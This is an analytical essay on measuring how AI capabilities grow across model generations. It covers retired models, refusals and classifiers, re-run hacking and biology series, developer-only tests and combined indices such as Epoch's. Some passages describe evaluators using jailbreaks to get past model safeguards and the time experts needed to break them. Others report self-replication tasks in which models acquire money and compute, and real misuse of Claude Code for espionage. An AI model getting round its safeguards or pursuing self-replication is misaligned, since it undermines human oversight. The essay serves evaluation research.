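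Recent models can also become unavailable for retesting. When METR published Time Horizon 1.1, it listed only old-protocol estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (122 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.1 (114 minutes). OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew all three between July and November 2026. Unless METR re-ran the models before they were withdrawn, it can't update those estimates through the developers' standard interfaces.

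### Testing before the shutdown

The simplest response is to run a model on every available task before it is retired. METR did this with o1-preview and the first version of GPT-4. OpenAI shut down the GPT-4 variant METR used, GPT-4-32k, on 6 June 2025, so METR presumably ran the new tasks on it at least seven months before publishing the result. Those runs preserved the earliest data point in the series measured with the new tasks.

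METR was fortunate to have those tasks ready. Its procedure takes one to two weeks per model, so 60 days' notice is enough to run an existing suite but probably not to design a new one. Evaluators could instead run old models on tasks that are currently too hard for them, and with larger token budgets than they seem to need. This would cost extra, and much of the money would be spent recording failures. But it is better to measure a zero on a 20-hour task than to assume it, and old models sometimes do better than expected.

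OpenAI includes a model's shutdown date, if it has set one, in the model information that software can request automatically. An evaluator can check this every day with a few lines of code, which makes it easier to plan around the shutdown. Using an account regularly also helps preserve access, since Google decided to restrict the Gemini 2.5 models to past users.

### Keeping the transcripts

The full transcripts that Epoch AI publishes record everything a model received and produced during a test, along with token counts and how the software scored each answer. OpenAI shut down the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in October 2026, but anyone can still read its answers to the GPQA Diamond questions.

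A reviewer can use transcripts to correct a model's score without running the model again. For example, a reviewer could read Yi-34B-Chat's badly formatted answers on GPQA Diamond and award points wherever the intended letter is clear. The reviewer would have to apply the same lenient rule to every model in the series, or the old model would have an unfair advantage.

Records of past runs can't show what the model would have done with another prompt, scaffold or task. This is a serious limit for agentic tests, because if a new scaffold gives the model a better tool at the third step, the rest of the old transcript is irrelevant. Researchers can therefore use old transcripts to correct scoring errors in a multiple-choice series, but not to find out how older models would have done on hacking tasks with today's agent scaffolds.

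Testers sometimes have reasons not to publish their records. Epoch AI doesn't publish its records for MATH Level 5 because of a copyright discussion, and for FrontierMath it shows only the answers to ten public questions. Testers of dangerous capabilities have an even stronger reason not to publish, since a successful transcript might contain instructions for an attack. They can still keep the records privately and rescore them.

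### Do preserved weights give testers access?

Re-running a model requires its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Anthropic announced its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* on 4 November 2025. The central promise, which Haggstrom quotes in *On model weight preservation*, is to keep the weights of all publicly released models, including retired ones, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models with significant internal use from then on, so it could preserve some that the public never sees.

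Anthropic's commitment doesn't include access for outside testers. Anthropic says that when a model is retired, researchers lose access to it for "ongoing and comparative studies", which include growth series. The company hopes to make past models public again but gives no date. According to the passage Haggstrom quotes, the obstacle is that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to their number.

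Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* again lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models. Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz applauds the promise to preserve model weights but wants practical ways to keep some access to earlier models.

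Preserving the weights is still worthwhile, because deleting them would rule out any future test. Anthropic could run a stored model on new tasks itself, or bring it back for a few weeks so that METR or AISI could. An evaluator doesn't need the permanent, high-volume service that makes old models expensive to maintain. Making several retired models available at the same time, for one scheduled fortnight a year, would be enough for many re-runs. None of the three developers' retirement policies includes such a programme.

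Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download and keep a copy. An evaluator who stores the exact file and the software that ran it can test the same model years later. Renting the model from a hosting company is less reliable because, as Epoch AI found, hosts can produce different scores from the same weights. Open models are therefore best suited to a long series of re-runs, but such a series tracks the progress of open models and can mislead about the frontier if the gap between open and closed models changes.

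### Models that refuse the test

Even a model that is still on sale may be hard to test for dangerous capabilities. Developers train models to decline some requests about weapons and hacking. Many also use classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or replies. Most scoring software counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so the score from a public re-run reflects both what the model can do and how often it refuses.

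Let r be the share of questions a model refuses and a its accuracy on the rest. Its score is then

s = (1 − r) × a

In an invented example, an older model answers every question and gets 50% right. A newer one refuses 40% of the questions and answers 80% of the rest correctly, so it scores 48% (0.6 × 80%). The series shows a 2-point decline, although the newer model may know far more.

Leaving out the refused questions would give the newer model 80% and a gain of 30 points. These figures are right only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. It might have done worse, because it probably refused the most hazardous questions, which may also be the hardest. The evaluator can be sure only that the score would have been between s and s + r, or between 48% and 88% here, if the model had refused nothing. The true change could therefore be anything from a loss of 2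 points to a gain of 38. This range is too wide to use in a forecast, but publishing it would be more honest than publishing the 48% alone.

Refusals can lower scores more in agentic tests, where one blocked step may end the attempt. Suppose a classifier blocks 2% of steps at random and a block always ends the run. A 10-step task then avoids a block 82% of the time, a 50-step task 36% of the time, and a 200-step task only 2% of the time. Real blocks aren't random, and an agent can sometimes continue after one, but safeguards probably still remove successes on the longest tasks first. Like a small token budget, they hide results on the tasks where newer models have improved most, and they can make a time horizon look far too short.

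Whether public re-runs overstate or understate growth depends on which models have the stricter safeguards. If developers add safeguards as models become more capable, re-runs will understate growth. But an older model may refuse more if its developer trained it to be overcautious and later corrected this. Developers can also change a classifier without renaming the model, so two runs of the same model a year apart may differ only in what the classifier blocks. An evaluator should therefore count refusals separately for every model and record the date of each run.

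### Who gets to test without the safeguards

OpenAI now gives users different levels of access for security work. Its *Changelog* describes two tiers of the Daybreak programme for approved defenders, introduced in August 2026. The first, Daybreak Blue, offers general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and similar work. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which can reproduce a vulnerability in an authorised test environment, and directed users to the Daybreak setup first. A score on a hacking benchmark may therefore depend on who ran the test as well as on the model and the scaffold.

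Official testers can get more access to a model than outsiders. As TNW reported in September 2026, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. An outsider who ran AISI's tasks on the public version would probably get a lower score, but the difference would be very weak evidence of what the model can do.

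AISI's access is better for measuring capability, but a model may still refuse because of its training, even with the classifiers off. To measure a growth rate, AISI also needs the same access to the older models. Comparing Astra without classifiers to an older model with them would overstate Astra's gain, because part of the difference would come from the change in safeguards. Other evaluators can't get this access, so they can't check AISI's scores by repeating the tests. They have to trust AISI, though it has no product to sell.

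The models most useful for these tests may also be withdrawn quickly. OpenAI will withdraw a preview of GPT-5.5 for cyber work on 1 February 2027, 88 days after announcing the decision. It recommends replacing it with "the most capable cyber model available to you", which will vary by customer. Anthropic has deprecated Claude Mythos Preview, which completed all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks, but hasn't yet set a retirement date. An evaluator with access to either model should run any new hacking tasks on it now.

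## What can each approach show about dangerous capabilities?

Re-running lets an evaluator try a new test on models from two years ago. Old release posts can't include those results because the test didn't exist yet. However, developers can test models that outsiders never see and switch off the safeguards on released ones, so some evidence about dangerous capabilities comes only from what developers publish.

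### A new test for old models

The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI built it and used it to test seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each generation did better than the one before. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

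AISI was right to count steps instead of recording only complete takeovers. None of the seven models took over the whole network, and the best single run stopped at step 22, so a pass-or-fail measure would have shown no progress in eighteen months. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026). The pass-or-fail score would then have jumped from 0% to 30%, with no earlier sign of improvement.

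Detailed results also show which part of a capability is growing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines two years of tests on more than 30 systems, includes 11 tasks related to self-replication, where an AI system copies itself to other computers. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. But the best models were much better at getting money and computing power than at copying themselves onto a new machine and staying there.

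That matters because a model would have to get through every stage in turn. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early stages, 40% at a third and 20% at a fourth. Someone who saw only its average of 60% would badly overestimate the danger, because its chance of completing all four stages is about 6% if the stages are independent.

### Hacking since 2019

The longest re-run series for hacking comes from Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, and covers models from GPT-2 to early 2026 releases. It grew out of a self-funded pilot by Sean Peters, a software engineer. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, combined five sets of tasks, 552 in all. The tasks ranged from typing a single command to a competition puzzle that took the first winning team 25 hours. He used METR's method to estimate each model's 50% time horizon.

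Peters had to test the oldest models differently. OpenAI no longer offered GPT-2, so he downloaded it and ran it on his own machine. For GPT-3, he used OpenAI's later replacement, davinci-002, and plotted it at GPT-3's 2020 release date. Both models only continue a piece of text, so he put the short command-line tasks into a template with worked examples. The other 190 tasks were capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. Peters gave both models zero on all of these without running them. Zero is a fair guess, but it means a third of each model's results are assumptions.

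Peters also wanted to include GPT-4 but left it out because he thought OpenAI had withdrawn it, so his trend has no models between March 2022 and June 2024. OpenAI had in fact scheduled two versions to keep running into 2026.

Peters found that the time horizon had doubled about every five months and that the best models had reached six minutes. The six-minute figure is uncertain. Each model tried each task only once, and the small o4-mini came out slightly ahead of the larger o3, which Peters thinks was probably chance. He also stopped every run after 15 or 25 tool calls, which is very few for a task that takes an expert team hours. That limit probably held back the newest models most.

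Peters (2025) set out the plan for a better study in *extending cyber task horizons*, with several attempts per task, human times estimated by security professionals, and two more benchmarks based on flaws in real software. Clark (2026) quotes the results in *Import AI 452*.

| | Peters's pilot | Lyptus |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 552 | 291 |
| Benchmarks | 5 | 7 |
| Human times | Mostly estimated with AI help | Calibrated by 10 security professionals |
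| Best 50% time horizon | 6 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| Doubling time since 2019 | About 5 months | 9.8 months |
| Doubling time since 2024 | – | 5.7 months |

The two studies' estimates of the doubling time since 2019 differ by a factor of two. One study found that the time horizon doubles every five months, which multiplies it by 5.3 each year. The other found a doubling every 9.8 months, which multiplies it by 2.3 each year. Both studies re-ran the models and start with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

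Most of the disagreement probably comes from the human task times. If the horizon doubled every five months and reached six minutes in spring 2025, GPT-2's horizon in 2019 would have been a few hundredths of a second, shorter than any task in Peters's collection. Lyptus estimates it at about 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

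*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a machine-written summary of Lyptus's work, gives task times from 5 seconds to 6.8 hours, compared with half a second to 25 hours in the pilot. If those figures are right, Lyptus raised the shortest times and lowered or removed the longest. The pilot's range spans about 17 doublings and Lyptus's about 12, so a model that advances from the easiest tasks to the hardest would appear to improve less on Lyptus's scale.

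For the hardest puzzles, Peters used the time the first team took to solve them, which reflects the fastest competitors rather than a typical expert. He also used these times as a guide when estimating others. In a discussion of the pilot, he had already agreed that this could be a big part of why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's horizons for programming.

Lyptus also tested the effect of the token budget, though apparently on only one model. The Decoder reports that raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which equals ten months of progress at a doubling time of 5.7 months. Lyptus takes this as a sign that it is still underestimating the rate of progress. That follows only if older models would have gained less from the extra tokens. Testing one model can't show that they would have, although AISI's hacking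 tests with large budgets support the idea.

A bigger problem with the 10.5-hour figure may be that Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, according to the machine-written summary. The model would then have had a second chance at those tasks as well as a larger token budget. If a model passed half its tasks, and then passed 30% of the failures on a second try with no extra tokens, its success rate would rise to 65%. A 10.5-hour horizon would also be an extrapolation, because it is longer than the longest task in the summary.

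The series is still good evidence that hacking ability has grown quickly, and it was cheap. In Manifund's *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, Peters puts the cost at roughly $70,000. About $10,000 went on running models, another $10,000 on the security experts, and most of the rest on salaries.

Lyptus ran open and closed models on the same tasks, so it could also estimate how far GLM-5, an open Chinese model, trailed the best closed ones. Clark reports a lag of 5.7 months. This estimate is useful for anyone planning safeguards, because a developer can't withdraw an open model once people have copied it.

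AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the February estimate predicted. AISI doesn't know whether that was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. The 4.7 months refers to the 80% time horizon since late 2024, so it isn't directly comparable with Lyptus's 5.7 months, which refers to the 50% horizon since the start of 2024.

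### Biology and the conditions of AISI's tests

AISI uses private questions for biology, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. Its two main question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each have over 280 open-ended questions on topics such as laboratory techniques and experiment design. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on biology and 48% on chemistry.

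AISI reports that, on biology, models from 2022 scored about 40% below the experts and the best models of 2025 scored about 60% above them. In absolute terms, scores rose from roughly 23% to 61%. AISI only began testing models in November 2023, so it must have obtained the 2022 models' scores retrospectively.

Models are closer to the maximum score on questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions of this type, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, which would be about 84%. That leaves only about 16 points to gain, so progress on this test will soon look slow however fast the underlying ability improves.

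AISI also had models write laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Two language models graded the protocols out of 10, and a score below 5 meant that something essential was missing. In late 2024, models wrote passing protocols for the first time, and AISI checked some of them in a laboratory. In a separate test of designing plasmids (circular pieces of DNA), models could find the right sequences online but struggled to put them together in the correct order. These tests measure skills closer to what an attacker would need than factual questions do, and the laboratory checks give some assurance that the protocol grades are meaningful.

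AISI estimates errors in the same way for every model. It runs each task 10 times unless it states otherwise, works out the success rate on each task, and calculates

SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the success rates across tasks and n is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error is 4 points. Someone who collects published scores usually can't do this, because the developers may not have reported results for each task or may have calculated their errors differently.

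However, the tests weren't identical over the two years. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted the score at the original release date. AISI acknowledges that if the later version was better, the plotted score is too high for the original model and the estimated growth rate is too low. Peters's use of davinci-002 in place of GPT-3 could have had the same effect.

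Some models also had different safeguards from the public versions, and AISI sometimes tested them before release. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't name the models in its charts, so readers can't tell which scores these differences affect. The report is therefore a poor source for checking an individual model, though it shows the general trend well.

AISI has also changed the number of runs. Its later post on Mythos Preview gives CTF results for models going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in November 2022. AISI ran the models up to Claude Opus 4 ten times and those from GPT-5 onwards five times, all with the same limit of 2.5 million tokens. Using fewer runs makes the newer scores slightly noisier but shouldn't make them higher or lower on average, so it's a reasonable way to save money.

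### What only developers can measure

Some developers have test sets that nobody else can use. Peters cites OpenAI's results on its internal CTFs, where GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Outsiders can't repeat the test, check it for faulty tasks or find out how an older model would have scored.

The same set of results includes a public test, CVE-Bench, that provides a partial check on the private one. In CVE-Bench, agents try to exploit known flaws in real web applications, and the score rose from 40% to 80%. Gains from different starting points are easier to compare as odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5's odds of success rose about sixfold on CVE-Bench and between eightfold and ninefold on the private test. The two gains are similar enough to make the private one believable, but OpenAI ran both tests, so a better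 scaffold or a larger budget could have raised both scores.

Outsiders may not be able to repeat a developer's result, even on a public benchmark. Peters notes that Claude Opus 4.5's 82% on Cybench comes from Anthropic's own subset of the tasks. To repeat that result, another evaluator would need to know which tasks Anthropic left out and use similar tools and limits.

Developers can also test a model with its safeguards off. AISI sometimes gets this access, but most evaluators don't. They can instead use a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards. AISI has found jailbreaks that work on many kinds of harmful request for every system it has tested. The answers are nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards, so they give evaluators a fair idea of the underlying model's knowledge.

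Getting past models' safeguards is becoming harder. AISI tried to get two models, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a method that was already public, but needed over seven hours and a new method to break the second's. An outsider who spends 10 minutes on every model would get good answers from the first and mostly refusals from the second.

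Developers also have the advantage of knowing their models well. AISI says that it often can't fine-tune a model (train it further for the test), doesn't use as much computing power per attempt as it could, and doesn't always build a special scaffold. When it spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 points. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a non-optimised one needed. A developer could do this work for every model it releases, but it might not do so for a test where a high score would be inconvenient.

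Developers publish some of the first evidence on unreleased models, but selected outsiders often get access too. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to AISI and to companies working on security. XBOW, a security company, had ten experts test the model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6. XBOW could make this comparison only because it also had results for the older model.

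A developer's risk level reflects a policy decision, so forecasters can't assume that the date it was assigned is the date a capability arrived. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk for hacking, and Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes this as a cautious decision that early warning signs can trigger. In Irregular's tests, the model did well on single tasks but completed none of the longer scenarios in a test called CyScenarioBench.

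### Trials with people

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps people do something dangerous is to give it to one group, withhold it from another and compare the results. Developers run such trials, and so does AISI. In one study, AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering viruses, compared with people who had only the internet (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean about 54% of the AI group did.

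AISI also paid for a trial on hacking, which the research organisation RAND published in May 2026 as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The trial studied people less skilled than expert hackers, a group that tests of an AI working alone would rarely cover.

These trials go out of date quickly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which people had eight hours to solve CTF exercises, using the best models of August 2025 as chatbots. Most novices failed the harder exercises, and technically skilled people also found them very difficult. RAND now finds that people with no security expertise can solve all of them with software such as Claude Code, which lets the model act on its own.

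That is a striking difference, but both the model and the way people used it had changed. To separate the two effects, RAND would have to test new participants with the 2025 models in today's software. It would also need new participants for every other comparison, because people remember the puzzles they have solved. Re-running a model on a benchmark may cost a few hundred dollars, while repeating a trial like this takes months. Estimates of how fast AI's help to people is growing will therefore rest on very few data points for a long time.

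### When a developer re-runs its own models

A developer can combine the benefits of both approaches because it has the weights of its old models, can turn off their safeguards, and can run them on a new private test. Suppose it improves a test and reports scores on it for both the old model and the new one in its new system card. Readers who compare this card with the old model's card have three of the four numbers in the earlier worked example, which is enough to separate the effect of the test from that of the model.

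If the new card repeats the old model's launch score without explanation, readers can't tell whether the test stayed the same or the developer copied an outdated score. The rise from 27% to 76% on OpenAI's internal CTFs is a reliable measure of progress only if OpenAI used the same exercises, tools and limits in August and November.

Running the same test on old and new models in one system card doesn't guarantee a useful comparison either. For example, OpenAI tested o1 and o3 the same way on the Virology Capabilities Test, but the single-answer format didn't show the progress that SecureBio later found. Developers also choose which older models to include, and a weak predecessor makes the new model look like a bigger advance.

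An older model can also change between tests while keeping the same name. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. According to The Decoder, the earlier version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time, so this result alone doesn't show that the later version was better. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

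A developer may have dozens of versions of a single model, and an older model's score could double between two cards just because the developer tested a different version. A card that gives a score for "Mythos Preview" therefore needs to specify the version, even when the developer ran the test itself.

### From a test score to a real attack

Neither approach shows how a model would do against a well-defended target. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders or defensive software, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to gain first. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. AISI is now building tests with active defences, on which it will be able to run any older models it still has access to. Until it runs them,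 there's no growth rate for attacks on defended networks.

Better defences could also cancel out some of the progress in attacking. RAND points out that tests of offence alone don't measure how much AI helps defenders. A model that finds more vulnerabilities, as Mythos Preview did in XBOW's tests, can help attackers or defenders, depending on who looks first. If both improve, successful attacks could become more or less common while scores on hacking tests keep rising.

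Low scores don't prove that a model is safe either. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to spy on about 30 targets. According to Peters, Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In summer 2025, Peters had put the best models' time horizon for hacking at six minutes. Even if the true figure was several times higher, it was far shorter than an espionage campaign. But people can plan a campaign themselves and give a model one short piece at a time, so a model may cause serious harm long before it can carry out a whole attack alone.

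Developers have some of the best evidence on actual misuse, because they can see what their customers do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, to classify a year of real attacks that Anthropic had investigated. It found reason to doubt that an attacker's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques they use, shows how dangerous they are. Hacking tests mostly reward sophistication, so this is a good reason not to treat their scores as a measure of risk. However, Anthropic's records cover only attackers it caught using Claude, and outsiders can't check those records by running tests.

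Estimating harm from a score therefore requires a separate model of how attacks happen. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes one attempt. The researchers asked human experts, and language models standing in for experts, what given scores on two hacking benchmarks would mean for the factors in a model of an attack, then combined the estimates by simulating many possible outcomes. The results suggested that AI makes attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets. But the link between scores and harm came from the experts' judgement. If experts disagree by a factor of ten about how many extra attacks a 20-point rise would cause, measuring the rise more accurately will improve the estimate of harm only a little.

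## Can re-run and published scores be combined in one series?

A long series usually needs both re-run and published scores, because developers have withdrawn some of the models and nobody has run others under the current protocol. A forecaster can combine them in one series if enough models have both scores to show how one scale converts to the other. The conversion is rough even between METR's old and new time horizons, although both come from one careful evaluator that lists them side by side for seven models.

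### The simplest join

The forecaster finds the models scored under both protocols, estimates a conversion from them, and applies it to the models with only one score. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so the obvious conversion is a constant factor. For the seven models that METR lists with both estimates, the geometric mean of the new-to-old horizon ratio is 0.96. The table compares this factor with a more flexible conversion, explained below. Horizons are in minutes.

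| Model | New ÷ old | New horizon, measured | Predicted by constant factor | Predicted by curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.65 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 0.42 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.07 | 60 | 54 | 55 |
| o3 | 1.29 | 121 | 90 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.17 | 101 | 83 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 1.55 | 214 | 133 | 173 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.11 | 320 | 278 | 439 |

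The average ratio is close to 1 only because the older models' horizons fell while the newer models' rose, and the changes roughly cancel. Applying the constant factor gives the November 2023 GPT-4 more than twice its measured horizon and gives GPT-5 a horizon 38% below its measured one. The factor also can't change the doubling time, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

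Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons gives the curve in the last column:

new = 0.35 × old^1.26

Each doubling on the old scale counts as 1.26 doublings on the new one. This conversion fits the seven models better overall than a constant factor does, but it would have predicted Opus 4.5 less accurately. Fitted to only the six older models, the same kind of curve predicts about 530 minutes and a constant factor predicts 272, while METR measured 320. At the new doubling time of 131 days, the curve's error equals about three months of progress.

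Noise is part of the problem. When METR ran five models on the old tasks with both its old and new software, the ratios still ranged from 0.65 to 1.34. A curve fitted to seven such ratios will partly fit noise. Also, none of the seven models had an old horizon between 9 and 56 minutes, so the curve's shape in that range is a guess.

A conversion can also work for most models but fail for the newest. In its March 2026 analysis, METR recalculated time horizons using only its private tasks, which make up about 85% of the suite. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

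A few public AI research tasks caused almost all of that fall. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at three of them, while Opus 4.5 had passed at most half of its attempts. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's analyst suspects that the model is simply good at this type of work. A conversion estimated from earlier models would have missed the change.

### What happens to METR's long trend?

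METR's trend since 2019 combines scores from two protocols, because METR carried over the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 without converting them.

That may be the best available choice. The curve above would reduce an old horizon of 30 seconds to about 9 seconds, but it is based on models with horizons of at least five minutes. None of the 73 tasks that METR added came from its set of very short tasks, which matter most for the weakest models, so GPT-2 might have scored about the same on both suites.

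It is harder to tell how the stronger models among the three would have scored on the new tasks. If GPT-3.5's horizon would have fallen, as GPT-4's did, the stitched series understates the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That could explain why METR finds the stitched trend slightly less straight than the old one, but so could random error.

An error in the earliest point affects a long trend less than a short one. Suppose a series covers six and a half years and doubles every 196 days, which makes about 12 doublings. If its first horizon should have been 58% lower, like that of the November 2023 GPT-4, the series should include another 1.2 doublings, and the doubling time calculated from the end points alone falls to 178 days. In a two-year series, correcting the same error would lower it from 196 days to 147. METR's stitched series is therefore decent evidence about growth since 2019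 but poor evidence about growth in any one early year.

Compilers can also mix older and recalculated scores without noticing. METR put Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes in January 2026, before it corrected its curve fitting. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's data file, gives a later value of about 4.9 hours, or 294 minutes, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 2.2-fold with the January figure for Opus 4.5, but 2.4-fold with the later figures for both. METR recalculated all the horizons, so compilers can use the later figures without any conversion.

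### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Converting one pair of protocols at a time is impractical when the scores come from dozens of benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts them all on one scale together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which assumes that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, both on the same scale. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

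Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists a difficulty of 145.4 for both WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Their slopes differ, at 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI.

Suppose model A has taken only WeirdML, scoring 59%, and model B has taken only ARC-AGI, scoring 25%. A's log-odds, the logarithm of 0.59 / 0.41, are 0.36. Dividing by WeirdML's slope of 0.08 gives 4.5, so A's capability is 145.4 + 4.5, or about 150. B's log-odds are −1.10, and dividing by ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 gives −5.2, so B's capability is about 140. The models are about 10 points apart, even though they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that A would score about 72% on ARC-AGI.

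The difficulties and slopes have to come from other models that were scored on both tests. In practice, software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing values that bring the predicted scores close to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to connect the tests.

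The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

This method can handle a change of protocol by treating each version of a test as a separate benchmark. Epoch AI does this with FrontierMath, whose original version had errors in about 40% of its problems. Epoch also rescales scores so that a perfect model would get 100%. On the hardest tier of the original version, where the highest achievable score was about 60%, a score of 30% becomes 50%.

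The index's main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. If a developer reports mainly coding scores for a model that is especially good at coding, the index will rate the model too highly overall.

### What developers' scores do to the index

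Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developers' reports for 14. Apart from Cybench, those 14 are mostly older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, so the early part of the trend probably relies more on developers' figures than the recent part.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may have picked scores that make their models look good, which could bias an index based only on those scores. It responds that it also uses its own runs and independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad.

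That reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. A model with three developer scores and one independent score can still be included in the index, and most of the evidence about it would come from its developer. However, exaggeration distorts the comparison only if it differs between models. If all developers inflated their MMLU scores equally in log-odds, the software would underestimate MMLU's difficulty, but its estimates of the models' capabilities wouldn't change.

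The direct test would be to refit the index without the 14 developer-reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues did two related checks. In the first, they dropped random groups of benchmarks 100 times. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year on their original scale, compared with 0.55 using all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests that the growth rate doesn't depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks in general, but the developer-reported benchmarks aren't a random group, so removing them could still change it more.

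The second check compared benchmarks that a leading developer had reported at least once with benchmarks that none had. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two to three months of progress at 0.55 units a year, but the difference was not statistically significant. The check covered only benchmarks created since 2024, so it left out 13 of the 14 developer-reported ones. It also dealt partly with a different problem, because the reported group included SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI had run itself. If a developer had trained its model to do well on that benchmark, Epoch AI's own run would show the same inflated ability.

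Ho and colleagues published their code, and their original fit took seconds, so anyone who doubts the developers' scores can remove them and run the fit again.

### Adding a term for the source of a score

Epoch AI's current formula allows for more random error on some benchmarks than on others, but has no term for who reported a score. A forecaster could add one:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b) + γP)

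P is 1 for a published developer score and 0 for an independent one. The new number, γ, measures in log-odds how much higher developers' scores tend to be. If γ is 0.2, a model that would score 50% in an independent run would score about 55% in its developer's report.

Estimating γ requires models that both sources have scored, because otherwise different values of γ can fit the same scores equally well. Suppose a developer reports 40% for an old model and an independent evaluator finds 60% for a new one on the same benchmark. If γ is 0.3, the old model would have scored 33% in the independent test, and the real gain is 27 points. If γ is −0.3, because the developer used a poor setup, the old model would have scored 47%, and the real gain is 13 points.

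Suppose a third model scored 52% in its developer's report and 45% in the independent run. The difference in log-odds gives a γ of 0.28, which supports the larger gain. Scores for different models on other benchmarks could also help estimate γ, but then a model's special strengths might be mistaken for exaggeration by its developer.

The index couldn't estimate γ from its current sources, because Epoch AI lists each benchmark under only one type of source. If every score on a benchmark comes from developers, adding γ has exactly the same effect as making the benchmark easier.

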